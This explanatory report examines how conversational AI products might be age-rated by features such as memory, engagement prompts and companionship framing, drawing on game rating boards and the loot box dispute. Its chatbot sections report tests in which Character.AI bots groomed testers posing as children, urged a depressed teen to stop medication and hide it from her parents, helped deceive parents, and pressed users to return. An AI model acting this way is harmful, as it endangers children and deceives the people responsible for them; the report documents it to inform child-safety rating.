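# Rating conversational AI products by their interactive features

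## What an age rating does, and why chatbots are hard to rate by content

An age rating is a label on a film, game or app that shows the youngest age a rating body considers it suitable for. Parents use it to choose, shops and app stores use it to decide who they will sell to, and in some countries the law makes it binding. Raters look mainly for violence, sex, bad language and drugs.

Chatbots are harder to rate, and children already use them widely. In a 2025 survey for *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, 64% of UK children aged 9 to 17 had used one. A chatbot generates its replies during the conversation, so a rater has no finished work to review. The rater can still grade the replies, which gives an output rating, based on how harmful or mature a product's text, images or sound are. The alternative is a feature rating, based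 on what a product lets the user do, or does to the user, regardless of the content of its replies.

### Ratings and the bodies that issue them

The Entertainment Software Rating Board, or ESRB, which the video game industry founded in 1994 and whose labels appear on games in North America, builds a rating from three parts. The age category runs from Everyone through Everyone 10+, Teen and Mature 17+ to Adults Only 18+. Beside it stand content descriptors, short labels that name the kind of content behind the category, such as fantasy violence or simulated gambling. The remaining part is the interactive element, a notice about a feature: purchases inside the game, contact with other users, location sharing or unrestricted internet access. Interactive elements have no influence on the ESRB's age category. A game in which strangers can talk to a child carries a notice about it, and may still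 carry the label Everyone. (Some boards in Europe have begun to let features move the age itself.)

Some raters examine the whole work before assigning these labels, while others rely on samples. At the USK, Germany's games rating body, testers play every submitted game to the end and present it to a committee of four child-protection experts and one representative of the federal states. At the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), at least two staff usually watch each cinema film, according to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The ESRB uses samples. For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends a video that includes the most extreme content, and at least three raters watch the video, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The raters do not play the game before rating it because, according to the ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a game can last 50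 hours and players can take it in many different directions.

Most apps get a rating with no such inspection beforehand. The developer answers one questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of national and regional boards, which uses the answers to assign an age, descriptors and interactive elements for each region. IARC says an algorithm issues the results immediately. The boards monitor and correct them afterwards. More than 19 million games and apps carry IARC ratings, too many for a committee to inspect individually.

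The remaining route is outside testing. Consumer groups, charities and youth-protection bodies buy or download a product and try it as a customer would, without needing the maker's cooperation. They have no authority to change the label.

Whether a rating is binding doesn't depend on how raters arrive at it. The ESRB system is voluntary, but every console maker refuses unrated games, so console publishers have little choice. The board can also fine publishers of boxed games up to $1 million for hiding content. German law has required publishers to submit games meant for minors since 2003, and a state representative issues the rating as an official act that a publisher can challenge, according to the USK. In Britain, a shop commits an offence if it sells a game rated 12, 16 or 18 to someone younger, while ratings of 3 and 7 are advisory, according to Business Companion's guide for traders,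 *Video recordings and games for sale and hire*. Whether a rating is binding can also depend on the medium. The BBFC's *What We Do* lists discs under its statutory work and streaming under its voluntary work, so the same film can have a binding rating on disc and a voluntary one online.

### The layers of a conversational AI product

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The developer adds written instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message. These set its tone, its task and the subjects to avoid. Many products add a persona, which can include a name, face, voice and character. Memory is a store of facts about the user that the software gives the model in later conversations. Tools connect the model to things outside the chat, such as a search engine or an email account. The surrounding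 app provides accounts, age checks, filters, notifications and payments.

Changing one layer of a chatbot can change how the whole product behaves. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared models with and without an assigned persona and found that, at the start of a conversation, the persona made models more likely to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

The same model can therefore sit inside very different products. ChatGPT is a general assistant for teenagers and adults, while FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear was a toy that also ran on a model from OpenAI. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested Kumma and other talking toys in 2025. PIRG wrote that some toymakers had added their own safeguards, that these varied in effectiveness, and that one toy would discuss sexual topics at length (reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). OpenAI suspended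 FoloToy after the findings came out, according to NPR's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). In March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models and built its own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes, da Costa reported in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. A parent could learn little about any of these toys from a rating of the model inside.

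### Why generated text resists a content rating

The staff who rate a film see the same film that the audience will see. Players take different paths through a game, but people wrote everything in it, so the publisher can show raters a video of its most extreme content. A chatbot's developer cannot make such a video because the chatbot generates its replies during conversations, and most of them do not exist when the product is rated.

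Rating boards have faced a milder form of this problem with platforms. PEGI, the European games rating system, replaced the age 7 rating on Roblox, where users make the games, with a parental guidance label. It explained that some apps have no predefined content to examine. The ESRB cannot rate the posts on social media apps, so in effect it rates the services' rules, giving most of these apps a Teen rating on condition that their community guidelines forbid nudity and graphic violence.

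A chatbot can give different replies even to the same message. Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to, let users call up as many as 30 alternative replies to a single message, so a rater would have to decide which to grade. *Charakter-Bots* (2026), a report by Germany's online youth-protection centre, found that the service often filtered the first reply to a sexualised message, but the alternatives repeatedly included replies that went along with it.

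A chatbot's safety can also improve or worsen as a conversation gets longer. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reports that when the group tested therapy-style characters on Character.AI, the bots at first discouraged users from abruptly stopping medication, but the safeguards weakened as the chats went on. *Persistent Personas?* found the opposite in its experiments, where refusals of unsafe requests rose over the course of the dialogue. A ten-minute test may therefore make a product look safer or less safe than it would in a longer conversation.

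The product also changes over time. OpenAI updated ChatGPT at least seven times during the Internet Matters research, which ran from March to July 2025, and withdrew one update within days because it had made the replies too agreeable. Any rating of ChatGPT's text from that spring would have described several slightly different products.

### The ParentsTogether test

Outside testers have still measured chatbots' output. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025, adult researchers from the American parents' group ParentsTogether Action, in partnership with the child-safety organisation Heat Initiative, posed as children on Character.AI. They opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose ten bots that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They talked to each bot for 15 minutes and gave the child's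 age within the first five. They then dropped the bots that merely echoed the user and held longer sessions, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions.

In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies, counting each long reply once. They classified 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

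This is strong evidence that such replies could reach a child. The accounts appeared in the company's systems to belong to minors, the user had given an age in the chat, the characters were popular, and Character.AI had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024. One transcript is enough to show a parent that the filters can fail, and the team published its transcripts in full.

The count is a much weaker measure of how often real children meet such text. The selection favoured the livelier bots, and the team tested no other chatbot for comparison. The testers also sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see how the bots would respond. In one chat, the adult playing a 14-year-old proposed that a homework bot pose as a school friend so that his parents would not worry, and the bot went along with it. In another, the tester mentioned only that she took medication for depression,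 and the bot suggested that she stop taking it and hide this from her parents. A real child might well have mentioned the medication, but it is unknown how many would have proposed deceiving their parents.

The German testers faced the same difficulty. *Charakter-Bots* explains that they had to ask the bots borderline questions and accept some influence on the results, which they tried to limit by reusing the same wording.

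*CompanionSafe* (2026) measures how much a companion chatbot's failure rate depends on the user. Its researchers had one language model play a companion, another play a user who applies pressure, and a third judge the replies. With the same three companion models and the same 130 test cases, the overall failure rate was 5.13% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. For the weakest companion, the rate ranged from about 12% to 46%. The researchers used the most effective simulated user in their main experiments, which suits a stress test but could easily overstate the risk to an ordinary customer.

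A tester can remove this source of variation by scripting the user's messages in advance. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to three models under three personas and collected 90,000 replies, so differences between personas could not come from the user. This makes the test less realistic, because a scripted user never reacts to the bot's replies.

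Character.AI told Mashable that nobody had consulted it before publication and that it could not comment on how the researchers designed the tests. It has since raised the minimum age for chatting with characters to 18, so the 669 replies came from a service that minors can no longer officially use.

### What an output rating would catch

The worst known harms nonetheless involve what chatbots said. In October 2024 a lawsuit in federal court blamed Character.AI for the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida earlier that year, after what Common Sense Media (2024), an American group that reviews media for families, called prolonged exposure to harmful content. In the ParentsTogether count, nearly three-quarters of the harmful replies fell outside the category of emotional manipulation and addiction. A rating based only on features could give the same label to a bot that urges a depressed girl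 to drop her medication and to one that sends her to a doctor. This weakness of feature ratings is a good reason to test output continuously, with fixed scripts and published methods, but a weaker reason to print the result on a label once, at release, and never update it.

The Florida complaint also went beyond the bots' words, accusing the company of knowingly designing, operating and marketing a predatory product to children. The ParentsTogether researchers found that the app set no clear limit on the length of a conversation, that the bots answered every message, and that many bots sent messages asking the user to come back when a tester took a break. Another team using different opening lines would probably have found the same behaviour. A developer can declare such properties before release, and a rater can check them with an account and some time.

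Interactive features are lasting properties of a product that shape how people use it. Four of them matter most for chatbots. Persistent memory stores facts about a user that the chatbot draws on in later conversations. An engagement prompt is anything a chatbot or its app does unasked to prolong a conversation or bring the user back. Companionship framing presents a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant through its design, persona or marketing. Tool access lets a chatbot act outside the conversation, for example by browsing the web, sending messages, running code or making payments.

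## How game rating boards came to rate mechanics

In December 1993, US senators held hearings on violent video games, including Mortal Kombat, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's spine. The industry founded the ESRB the next year under threat of a government rating system. PC Gamer notes that early game ratings generally arose from fear of sex and violence. The ESRB's age categories still depend on content alone.

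Boards in Germany, Australia and most of Europe have since gone further, and can now raise a game's age rating because of how it sells things. The German board and PEGI, which rates games for most of Europe, can also raise the rating because of how a game lets players talk to each other or encourages them to return each day.

### The ESRB's notices

As games added shops, chat and online accounts, the ESRB used notices called "interactive elements" to disclose these features. In April 2018 it extended the notices to boxed games, starting with "In-Game Purchases" and "Users Interact". On 13 April 2020 it added the notice "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)".

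Under the ESRB's *Introducing a New Interactive Element* (2020), a game gets the longer notice if it sells digital goods for real money, or for in-game currency that real money can buy, and players don't know before paying which goods they will get. This includes loot boxes, card packs, prize wheels and gacha games, whose players collect characters or items through repeated random draws. The longer notice replaces the ordinary one, even if the game also sells extra levels or costumes at a fixed price.

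The requests for this more detailed notice came mainly from game enthusiasts. The board's research found that parents worried far more about a child being able to spend real money at all than about the purchase being random.

The board avoided the words "loot box" because fewer than a third of parents had heard the term and knew what it meant, and because it leaves out other kinds of random purchase. Almost any feature label would have the second problem. If a rule names one popular design, a developer can sell the same random draw as a "mystery award" and truthfully answer no on the form. Later boards also defined the mechanism by how it works. Australia's definition of a paid loot box, for example, covers any virtual container, "however described".

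PEGI also used notices. PEGI's *What do the labels mean?*, as it stood in 2024, listed in-game purchases as a descriptor, to which PEGI sometimes added a line about random items. Neither set a game's age rating. Of the games PEGI rated in 2023, 20.8% offered in-game purchases and 3% included paid random items, according to the trade association Video Games Europe (2024).

A notice places little burden on a publisher and doesn't stop any child from playing a game, but it has no effect unless a parent reads it and acts. At a June 2026 meeting with European online-safety workers, PEGI acknowledged this while explaining its change of approach. The meeting notes, Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026), record that parents were more concerned about screen time and spending than about content. PEGI had traditionally answered that parents had tools to limit both, but those tools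 work only when parents are actively involved, and not all are.

Parents seem to act on age ratings. At the meeting, PEGI (2026) presented a survey of 5,114 parents whose children play games, of whom 79% recognised the age icons. Among those who did, 75% had used the labels when buying a game for a child, and 50% said they always followed them. The survey did not include the same questions about notices, so it cannot show that a higher age rating works better than a warning about loot boxes. But it suggests why a board that wanted parents to notice a feature would factor it into the age rating.

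### Germany weighs each game

Germany was the first country to rate game mechanics. A 2021 reform of its Youth Protection Act allowed the USK, the German game rating board, to consider risks from using a game as well as from its content, and the USK has applied the new rules to games submitted since 1 January 2023. The law lists six sources of such risk: communication and contact, purchases, gambling-like mechanisms, mechanisms that encourage excessive use, sharing user data without consent, and sales appeals unsuitable for the player's age.

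The board prints two sets of labels. One set reports functions, such as chats, location sharing, in-game purchases and purchases with random objects. The other gives the reasons for the age, and here the USK has four criteria that concern features:

- Increased incentives to buy, such as a confusing shop with several currencies, advantages for players who pay, or intrusive messages that an offer is about to expire.
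- Pressure to play excessively, such as push messages, season passes, gifts for returning players, or the loss of progress or a character after staying away.
- Increased communication risks, such as unrestricted chat with no means of reporting or blocking anyone.
- Contact risks, such as a visible real name or location.

Chat can appear only as a notice on one game and as a reason for the age rating on another. Random purchases have their own function notice, and a committee can also count them towards the age rating as a gambling-like mechanism.

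The USK's guiding criteria (2022) set out how a feature listed in a notice can also affect the age rating. The feature must be a lasting part of the game itself, so short promotions and features of the surrounding platform don't count. If a feature qualifies, the committee first works out an age from the content alone. The higher this age is, the less closely the committee needs to examine the features, since they have less room to change the result.

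The committee then checks the functions the publisher has declared and the resulting labels. If a label looks insufficient as a warning, the committee forecasts the risk by considering how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether a player can avoid the feature, and how central the feature is to the game. It also considers safeguards that would make the harm less likely or less serious. Only a significant remaining risk to the child's "personal integrity" justifies a higher age rating.

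Personal integrity is a broad legal idea that covers a child's mental well-being, privacy, social standing and freedom to make decisions, including financial ones. The criteria require a lasting disturbance, so irritation alone is not enough. Committees must consider vulnerable children as well as average ones, but not extreme cases.

An in-game shop has no fixed age rating in Germany. When the USK announced the rules, it gave the example of a game with purchases that remained suitable from age 6, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *USK adds loot boxes and online risks to age ratings*. The board later defended this approach to the European Commission, which was consulting on a law against manipulative design. In its draft reply, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Konsultation zur Folgenabschätzung des Gesetzes über digitale Fairness* (2025), the USK argued that a countdown timer can be an integral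 part of play and that the option to buy things is not a risk in itself. In the board's view, the deciding factor is the age at which players can recognise such a mechanism, keep some distance from it and control their own behaviour.

The FIFA football series shows how much difference the new rules can make. Games up to FIFA 23 were rated 0 in Germany, meaning no age restriction. The next game, rated under the new rules, got a 12, with labels for increased incentives to buy and pressure to play excessively, according to Müller (2025), in *Digitale Welten im Übermaß?!*. Petra Müller is deputy chair of the KJM, Germany's commission for the protection of minors in the media.

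Case-by-case judgments have gradually produced something closer to written rules. From January 2025, the USK's advisory board wrote the committees' experience into the guiding criteria, including a heading for problematic advertising. Müller describes an established practice of rating games with "monetisation models" between 12 and 18. This seems close to a minimum rating of 12, although the board still insists on judging every case separately.

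### How many German ratings changed

The best available figures are for 2024. Just under 30% of the games the USK examined had potential risks of use, such as chats, purchases or loot boxes, and about a third of those received a higher age rating as a result, according to *Entertainment Software Self-Regulation Body* by game, the German games industry association that owns the USK. The USK carried out 1,515 rating procedures that year, according to the trade outlet GamesMarket. That works out to roughly 450 games with risks of use, of which about 150, or a tenth of all the games examined, received a higher age rating.

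Some reports give a figure three times as large. Steininger, also writing for GamesMarket, reported that around one-third of all games had received a higher age rating for risks of use since the USK began to consider these risks. This cannot be right for 2024, because a smaller share of that year's games carried any such risk. Most likely, the figure originally covered only some games and that qualifier was dropped. Müller gives 30% of the games "affected", and the USK's draft reply gives more than 30% of games with online functions. Both fit the association's account if "affected" and "with online functions" mean roughly the games that carry a risk of use.

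The association says that the other two-thirds did not get a higher age rating because they already had sufficient parental controls. That probably doesn't explain every case. Under the USK's criteria, a committee can also decide that a label is enough warning, and a game already rated 18 for violence cannot be rated higher.

A tenth is still a substantial change for a country's ratings, but it counts only changed labels, not whether children then spent less money or played for fewer hours. It also covers only games that went before a committee, and committees accounted for fewer than two in every thousand new USK labels in both 2024 and 2025. The automated IARC system issued about one million USK labels for online games and apps in 2024. In 2025 it issued 1.3 million, while committees carried out 1,675 reviews, according to GamesMarket's *USK Annual Statistics*.

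### Australia sets a minimum

Australia gave its classifiers much less discretion. Since 22 September 2024, any newly classified game that sells chance-based items has needed at least an M rating, and any with simulated gambling has needed R 18+. According to Australian Classification's *New mandatory classifications for gambling-like content in video games*, an M rating advises against play by children under 15 but does not restrict sales, whereas an R 18+ rating makes it illegal to sell the game to anyone under 18. A 12-year-old can therefore still lawfully buy a game with loot boxes.

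The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Computer Games 2023* (2023) covers chance-based purchases in about a line per category. The guidelines have six "classifiable elements": themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. None of these obviously covers in-game purchases, and the government put chance-based ones under themes. At PG, the level below M, classifiers can judge whether violence is mild, infrequent and justified by context, but they have no such discretion over paid random items, which are not allowed at all.

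The same document also deals with interactivity in an older way. Its guidance to classifiers is that an act may have more impact when the player performs it, so inflicting a realistic injury can weigh more heavily than watching one. Because this approach only adds weight to violent or sexual content, a loot box in a football game without such content needs a separate rule.

The minimum rating applies automatically to any game with a purchase that meets the definition. A purchase meets it if chance determines what the player gets and the player can pay with real money, or with in-game currency that real money can buy. According to Australian Classification's *New mandatory classifications for gambling-like content in games*, a set of answers for developers, loot boxes still count as paid if only a second currency opens them but players can get it by exchanging a currency they bought. They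 also count if players can earn the currency through play as well as buy it. Chance alone is not enough, so a Monopoly-style game with dice does not meet the definition unless it sells random items of unknown value.

Simulated gambling has five conditions, and a game must meet all of them:

1. The player can interact with the activity.
2. It resembles or works like a real betting or gambling service that has an age limit.
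3. The player has to stake something of value.
4. The outcome is random.
5. The player can lose the stake.

Neither the type of currency nor the amount of gambling in the game makes a difference here. A slot machine in the background does not raise the rating, but if the player can use it, the game will probably be rated R 18+, even if the machine is a minor diversion in a long fantasy adventure. The adventure would then be under the same legal restriction as an app that contains only slot machines.

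### PEGI's criteria of 2026

PEGI announced its own minimum ages on 12 March 2026, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, and has applied them to newly submitted games since 1 June. The four groups of criteria cover in-game purchases, paid random items, communication, and play-by-appointment, which is PEGI's name for mechanisms that reward players for returning on schedule or punish them for staying away. GamesMarket quotes PEGI's announcement on the ages for purchases and random items, and Better Internet for Kids recorded the full range of ages at the June meeting.

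| Feature | Minimum age | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for returning | 7 | Daily quests, login streaks |
| Time-limited or quantity-limited offers | 12 | Countdown timers, paid subscriptions; 7 if spending is off by default |
| Penalties for staying away | 12 | Loss of content or status that the player already has |
| Paid random items | 16 | Loot boxes, card packs, gacha systems; 18 in some cases |
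| Unrestricted communication | 18 | No muting, blocking, reporting or moderation |
| Blockchain items | 18 | Purchases linked to cryptocurrency or NFTs (tradable digital tokens) |

PEGI found "addictive" too hard to define, since the word might describe problematic play or just a player who loves a game. It chose a criterion that raters can check, which is whether a player can lose content or status by failing to return. PEGI set the rating for such losses at 12 because it regards them as a punishment that younger children do not understand. It thinks rewards for returning can be part of the fun, like a cliffhanger at the end of an episode, and rates them 7 mainly to inform parents.

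This solution is neat, but the line between reward and penalty is less firm than it appears in the table. A login streak counts as a reward, yet a child who has kept one going for 200 days may well feel that missing a day is a penalty. PEGI's test is based on what the game takes away, which a rater can establish, rather than on the player's feelings, which vary from child to child.

Unlike the other age ratings, the 18 for unrestricted communication can be avoided by adding basic protections. PEGI expects few games in the EU to lack them, because most companies already have some. The rule therefore acts mostly as a safety standard, with the adult rating as the penalty for ignoring it. Blockchain games are unlikely to change much either. PEGI told the meeting that their publishers have not objected to an 18, since they are not aiming at minors.

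The rule on limited offers may cover more than its name implies, since PEGI's presentation lists paid subscriptions as an example alongside countdown timers. Applied literally to chatbots, the rule would set a minimum age of 12 for any product with a monthly plan, even one that didn't pressure users to buy. A board that borrowed the rule would need to decide whether its concern was the payment or the pressure.

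### Notices, weighing and floor rules

Game rating boards have arrived at three designs. The ESRB only adds notices for features, which never change the age rating. The USK weighs features case by case. Australia and PEGI have floor rules, under which a feature sets a minimum age whatever else the product contains.

A non-violent football game with a shop that sells random card packs could get four different ratings, even if the boards agreed on every fact about it. In North America it could stay at Everyone, with a notice. In Germany a committee would weigh the shop against the safeguards and might well choose 12, as it did for FIFA 23's successor. Australia would require at least an M, which is not recommended for under-15s, and PEGI would require a 16.

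The argument for weighing features is that common ones vary greatly in how they work. Müller describes a study for the KJM, published in 2023, that examined ten widely played games, including Minecraft, Fortnite and World of Warcraft. The researchers found "dark patterns", designs that manipulate a player's choices, in all ten, but concluded that the risk varied greatly from game to game. A broad rule that set a high age for any dark pattern would have put all ten in the same category, so parents could not have used the rating to tell which were worse.

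A committee can also correct for a theme that sounds worse than it is. In 2024 the USK rated Balatro, a card game based on poker hands, at 12 with an explanatory label, while PEGI at first rated it 18. According to GamesMarket, the USK was able to give the lower rating because it has labels for risks of use.

Weighing is slow, however, and requires people. The USK draws on about 50 outside experts for its reviews. A developer cannot be sure of the result before submitting a game, and two committees might reasonably disagree about the same shop. With a floor rule, developers know the result in advance, and a questionnaire can apply the rule. Australian Classification told developers that the IARC form would produce the new minimum automatically once someone answered yes to paid random items or simulated gambling. PEGI is adding its own criteria to version 11 of the same form. For the many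 apps that no committee sees, the practical choice is therefore between a notice and a floor rule, with human review for complaints and spot checks.

A fixed age suits features with definitions as tight as Australia's, and the case for one weakens as a feature becomes harder to define. Raters can answer yes or no when asked whether a player can buy an item without knowing what it is. They can't do that when asked whether a game puts pressure on the player to return, unless someone specifies the pressure, as PEGI did with the loss of content.

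A floor rule also requires a board to defend a single minimum age for every product it covers. A German committee can explain why 12 seems right for the particular in-game shop it is reviewing. PEGI had to choose one age for all paid random items, and it chose 16 even though academics had said there was no hard evidence of harm.

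## The loot box dispute: acting on a mechanic before harm is proved

PEGI set its minimum age of 16 for paid random items after about eight years of argument over loot boxes, most of it about gambling law. If a loot box was gambling, a state could license or ban it without involving a rating board. Regulators in Belgium and the Netherlands tried this first, with little success.

Publishers had a lot of money at stake. *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* (2022), a review by the UK culture department (DCMS), cited a projection that the UK loot box market would be worth £700 million at the end of 2019, about a fifth of UK game software sales. More than half of the 100 top-grossing games in each of the Apple and Google app stores contained loot boxes.

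### The gambling test

According to *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*, a guide to the dispute by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, American laws generally treat an activity as gambling only if the player must pay, chance decides the result, and there is a prize of value.

A developer can try to remove the payment, the chance or the prize from a loot box. It can avoid payment by selling loot boxes only for a virtual currency that arguably has no value. It can avoid chance by revealing the contents first. Valve, which makes the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, does this in Germany because of the country's gambling rules, according to PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit*. A developer can avoid a prize by locking each item to the winner's account so that nobody can sell it.

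Most loot boxes avoid being classed as gambling because of how the law defines a prize. A player may badly want a rare footballer from a card pack, but if the player can't sell or transfer the card, it is arguably not a prize in law. Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that the industry's lawyers share this reading but that the law is not settled. Some courts have accepted it. Cote's *Loot Box Update* reports that a federal court, in a California case about Google's app store, held that a player's enjoyment of an item was not a "thing of value", though it noted that tradable prizes might change the outcome. Trellis' *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Loot Box Gambling Allegations* reports that federal courts reached similar conclusions in cases against Apple and the game developer Supercell.

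Whether a prize can be resold has little to do with the risk to a child. A nine-year-old who spends £50 on packs of footballers is, if anything, better off if the footballers can be resold, since some of the money might come back. Yet those packs are closer to gambling in law.

### Four European outcomes

In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law, and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a licence. In *Breaking Ban*, a peer-reviewed study published in January 2023, Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82% still made money from random purchases. Among the games rated suitable for players aged 12 and over, the figure was 80.2%. Xiao (2023) reports in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* that Belgium's justice minister accepted the results.

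Xiao credits the ban with starting a public debate and probably protecting players of some well-known games. But an unenforced ban can give parents a false sense of security, and it lets games that ignore the law replace those that more responsible companies withdrew. Stricter enforcement might not have been enough, because players could easily get around the technical blocks, and the most dedicated players, who probably spend the most, had the strongest reason to try.

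In October 2019, the Dutch gambling regulator found that the packs in FIFA 19's Ultimate Team mode, in which players assemble a squad of footballers, were an unlicensed game of chance (Kansspelautoriteit, 2019). It made an order against two Electronic Arts companies, with a penalty of up to €5 million each, and a court in The Hague upheld the order in October 2020. Part of the regulator's case was that the footballers often had a high value and that players could sometimes trade them.

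On 9 March 2022 the country's highest administrative court revoked the penalty. According to CMS's *Dutch court rules FIFA loot boxes not a game of chance*, the court held that opening a pack was not a game in its own right. Players obtained the vast majority of packs to take part in the football game, and Electronic Arts said that 92% could be acquired only through play. Players used the contents to build teams for matches, so the packs added an element of chance to a game of skill.

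Austria's Supreme Court later ruled similarly on the same game, dismissing a player's claim for money spent on packs. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court Shifts the Playing Field* (2026) explains that the court saw skill as the deciding factor in Ultimate Team because an experienced player could stay competitive with an average squad. The court disregarded unofficial resale markets because the game's terms prohibited players from converting items into money. Despite these two rulings, a loot box that worked as an independent game of chance could still be gambling in either country.

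This reasoning makes sense in gambling law but would be a poor guide for an age rating. A loot box is harder to treat as gambling when it is part of a good game of skill, and a good game is also likely to attract more children.

Britain decided in 2022 not to extend its gambling law to loot boxes. The culture department, DCMS, argued that players could not normally cash out their prizes, and that a change would mean rewriting gambling taxes, greatly expanding the regulator and perhaps covering unrelated random rewards. It asked the industry to stop children from buying loot boxes unless a parent enabled the purchases, and said it would consider legislation if companies failed to act.

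According to CMS's *Loot boxes*, the industry published 11 principles in 2023, and the first promised technical controls to stop anyone under 18 from acquiring a loot box without a parent's consent or knowledge. Companies had until July 2024 to implement them. The children's rights charity 5Rights reported in *Research reveals “non-existent” enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes* that research published by the Royal Society had found "widespread" non-compliance and "non-existent" enforcement. The government commissioned its own study and told the House of Lords in January 2026 that it would publish it in the coming months, according to Westminster Brief's *In-game Purchases* (2026).

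Belgium threatened to prosecute companies and Britain relied on their promises, but many companies ignored the rules in both countries. A stricter law would not have fixed this unless someone checked the games.

### The cases against Valve

Counter-Strike 2 is harder for the industry to defend because its prizes are easy to sell. A player opens a case with a key that costs $2.49 and receives a random "skin", a decorative design for a weapon. In *Slot Machines in Disguise*, Baldocchi (2026) values the market for the game's items at $4.3 billion and reports that players sell skins on a marketplace run by Valve, which takes 15% of each sale. Players can spend the proceeds only in Valve's store, but they can buy hardware there and resell it. They can also sell their skins for cash on outside sites.

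New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve on 25 February 2026 under the state's constitution and criminal law, calling its loot boxes "quintessential gambling", according to CBS News' *New York AG Letitia James sues video game giant Valve*. The state wants Valve to stop selling loot boxes in New York and pay three times the profit it made from them. New York's gambling law counts "any token, object or article exchangeable for money or property" as something of value, which seems to cover skins.

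In May, Valve asked the court to dismiss the case. *Valve files motion to dismiss New York lawsuit* sets out its arguments. Valve says that buyers have no stake to lose because each receives exactly one skin. It also says that the state's reading of "exchangeable" would have no limit because people can resell almost any object. The state's complaint alleges that most skins are practically worthless and that players pay for the chance of a valuable one.

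The state has the stronger argument about the stake. A slot machine that returned a penny on every losing spin would also always give the player something, but most people would still call it gambling. Valve's comparison with baseball cards is harder to answer. Children buy sealed packs, rare cards sell for large sums, and no American court has settled whether the packs are gambling. Frankfurt Kurnit recounts that buyers sued card makers under racketeering law in the 1990s and 2000s. The courts dismissed those cases without ruling on gambling, because the buyers had received the cards they paid for.

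Players in Washington state also brought three proposed class actions, which a federal judge in Seattle merged in April 2026 (Adlin, 2026, *3 Valve 'Loot Box' Suits Merged, Hagens Berman To Rep Users*). The complaints rely partly on a state law that lets people recover money lost at illegal gambling. Earlier rulings there are mixed. Baldocchi cites a case that survived early dismissal because players needed a game's virtual currency to keep playing, even though they could get more for free by waiting. But according to Trellis, a federal appeals court in 2022 upheld the rejection of consumer-protection claims over Valve's loot boxes and noted that Washington's courts and lawmakers had not classified loot boxes as gambling.

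News outlets had reported no ruling on Valve's motion in New York by the start of October 2026, and the latest step they had reported in Washington was the merger. Even a complete victory for New York would probably not affect the many loot boxes whose contents players cannot sell, so it would not help a parent worried about a child buying football packs.

### The evidence on harm

A rating board can act without deciding whether loot boxes are gambling, but it needs some reason to think they are bad for children. The evidence for that is incomplete. A review that DCMS commissioned from the research programme InGAME found a consistent association between loot box use and problem gambling across 15 peer-reviewed studies. It also found early evidence that people who spent more on loot boxes had more severe gambling problems. A consistent association can still be weak, so the number of studies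 does not show how serious any harm is.

The association might arise because loot boxes lead players into gambling, because people who already gamble are drawn to loot boxes, or because impulsive people are prone to both. DCMS reported some evidence of "gateway effects" in both directions between loot boxes and gambling, but concluded that research had not established a cause.

The link between loot boxes and gambling problems appears to be stronger among older teenagers than among adults. Zendle and colleagues, whose 2019 work Baldocchi quotes, suggested that loot boxes may cause gambling problems in older adolescents, let companies profit from adolescents who already have such problems, or both.

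The two readings support different remedies. If loot boxes cause gambling problems, keeping younger children away from them could prevent some of those problems. If they mainly take money from teenagers who already gamble, a high age rating would restrict many children to protect a few, and a cap on spending might do more good.

Longitudinal studies, which follow the same players over time, can show whether loot box spending came before or after gambling. Knowing the order would weaken some explanations, but it would not exclude a shared cause such as impulsiveness, which could lead a child to buy loot boxes at 12 and to bet at 18. An experiment that assigned some children to buy loot boxes could separate these possibilities, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow it.

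Players' own accounts are vivid but unrepresentative. DCMS received more than 32,000 responses to its survey, and 57% of the players who answered the relevant question said they had broken limits they had set for themselves. But 98% of the players who responded had opened a loot box, whereas only 7% of players in an Ipsos Mori survey for an industry association had paid for one in the previous year. The DCMS responses are good evidence that some keen players struggle to control their spending, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

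The InGAME review also found it difficult to tell which kinds of loot box were most problematic. This leaves a board little basis for treating a cheap cosmetic pack differently from an expensive one that helps the player win.

### Whether to act without proof

PEGI knew about these gaps when it chose a 16 rating. According to the Better Internet for Kids notes of PEGI's June 2026 briefing, the academics who saw no hard evidence of harm also saw none that loot boxes would lead to gambling. They presumably meant proof of causation, since the association was already well documented.

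The precautionary case for the 16 rating is that restricting harmless loot boxes would be a much less serious mistake than failing to restrict harmful ones. If loot boxes turn out to be harmless, PEGI can lower the rating, though publishers will have lost some sales and some children will have missed a football game for a few years. But if PEGI waits and they turn out to be harmful, raising the rating later will not help the teenagers who have already developed a gambling problem.

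Waiting for proof could also take a long time, because publishers hold the records of who bought what, and DCMS was still calling for better access to data in 2022. If boards acted only on proof, companies would have a reason to withhold those records. Some of the concern also doesn't depend on gambling. Respondents to the British review pointed out that children have weaker impulse control and a poorer grasp of probability, so they can overspend on packs.

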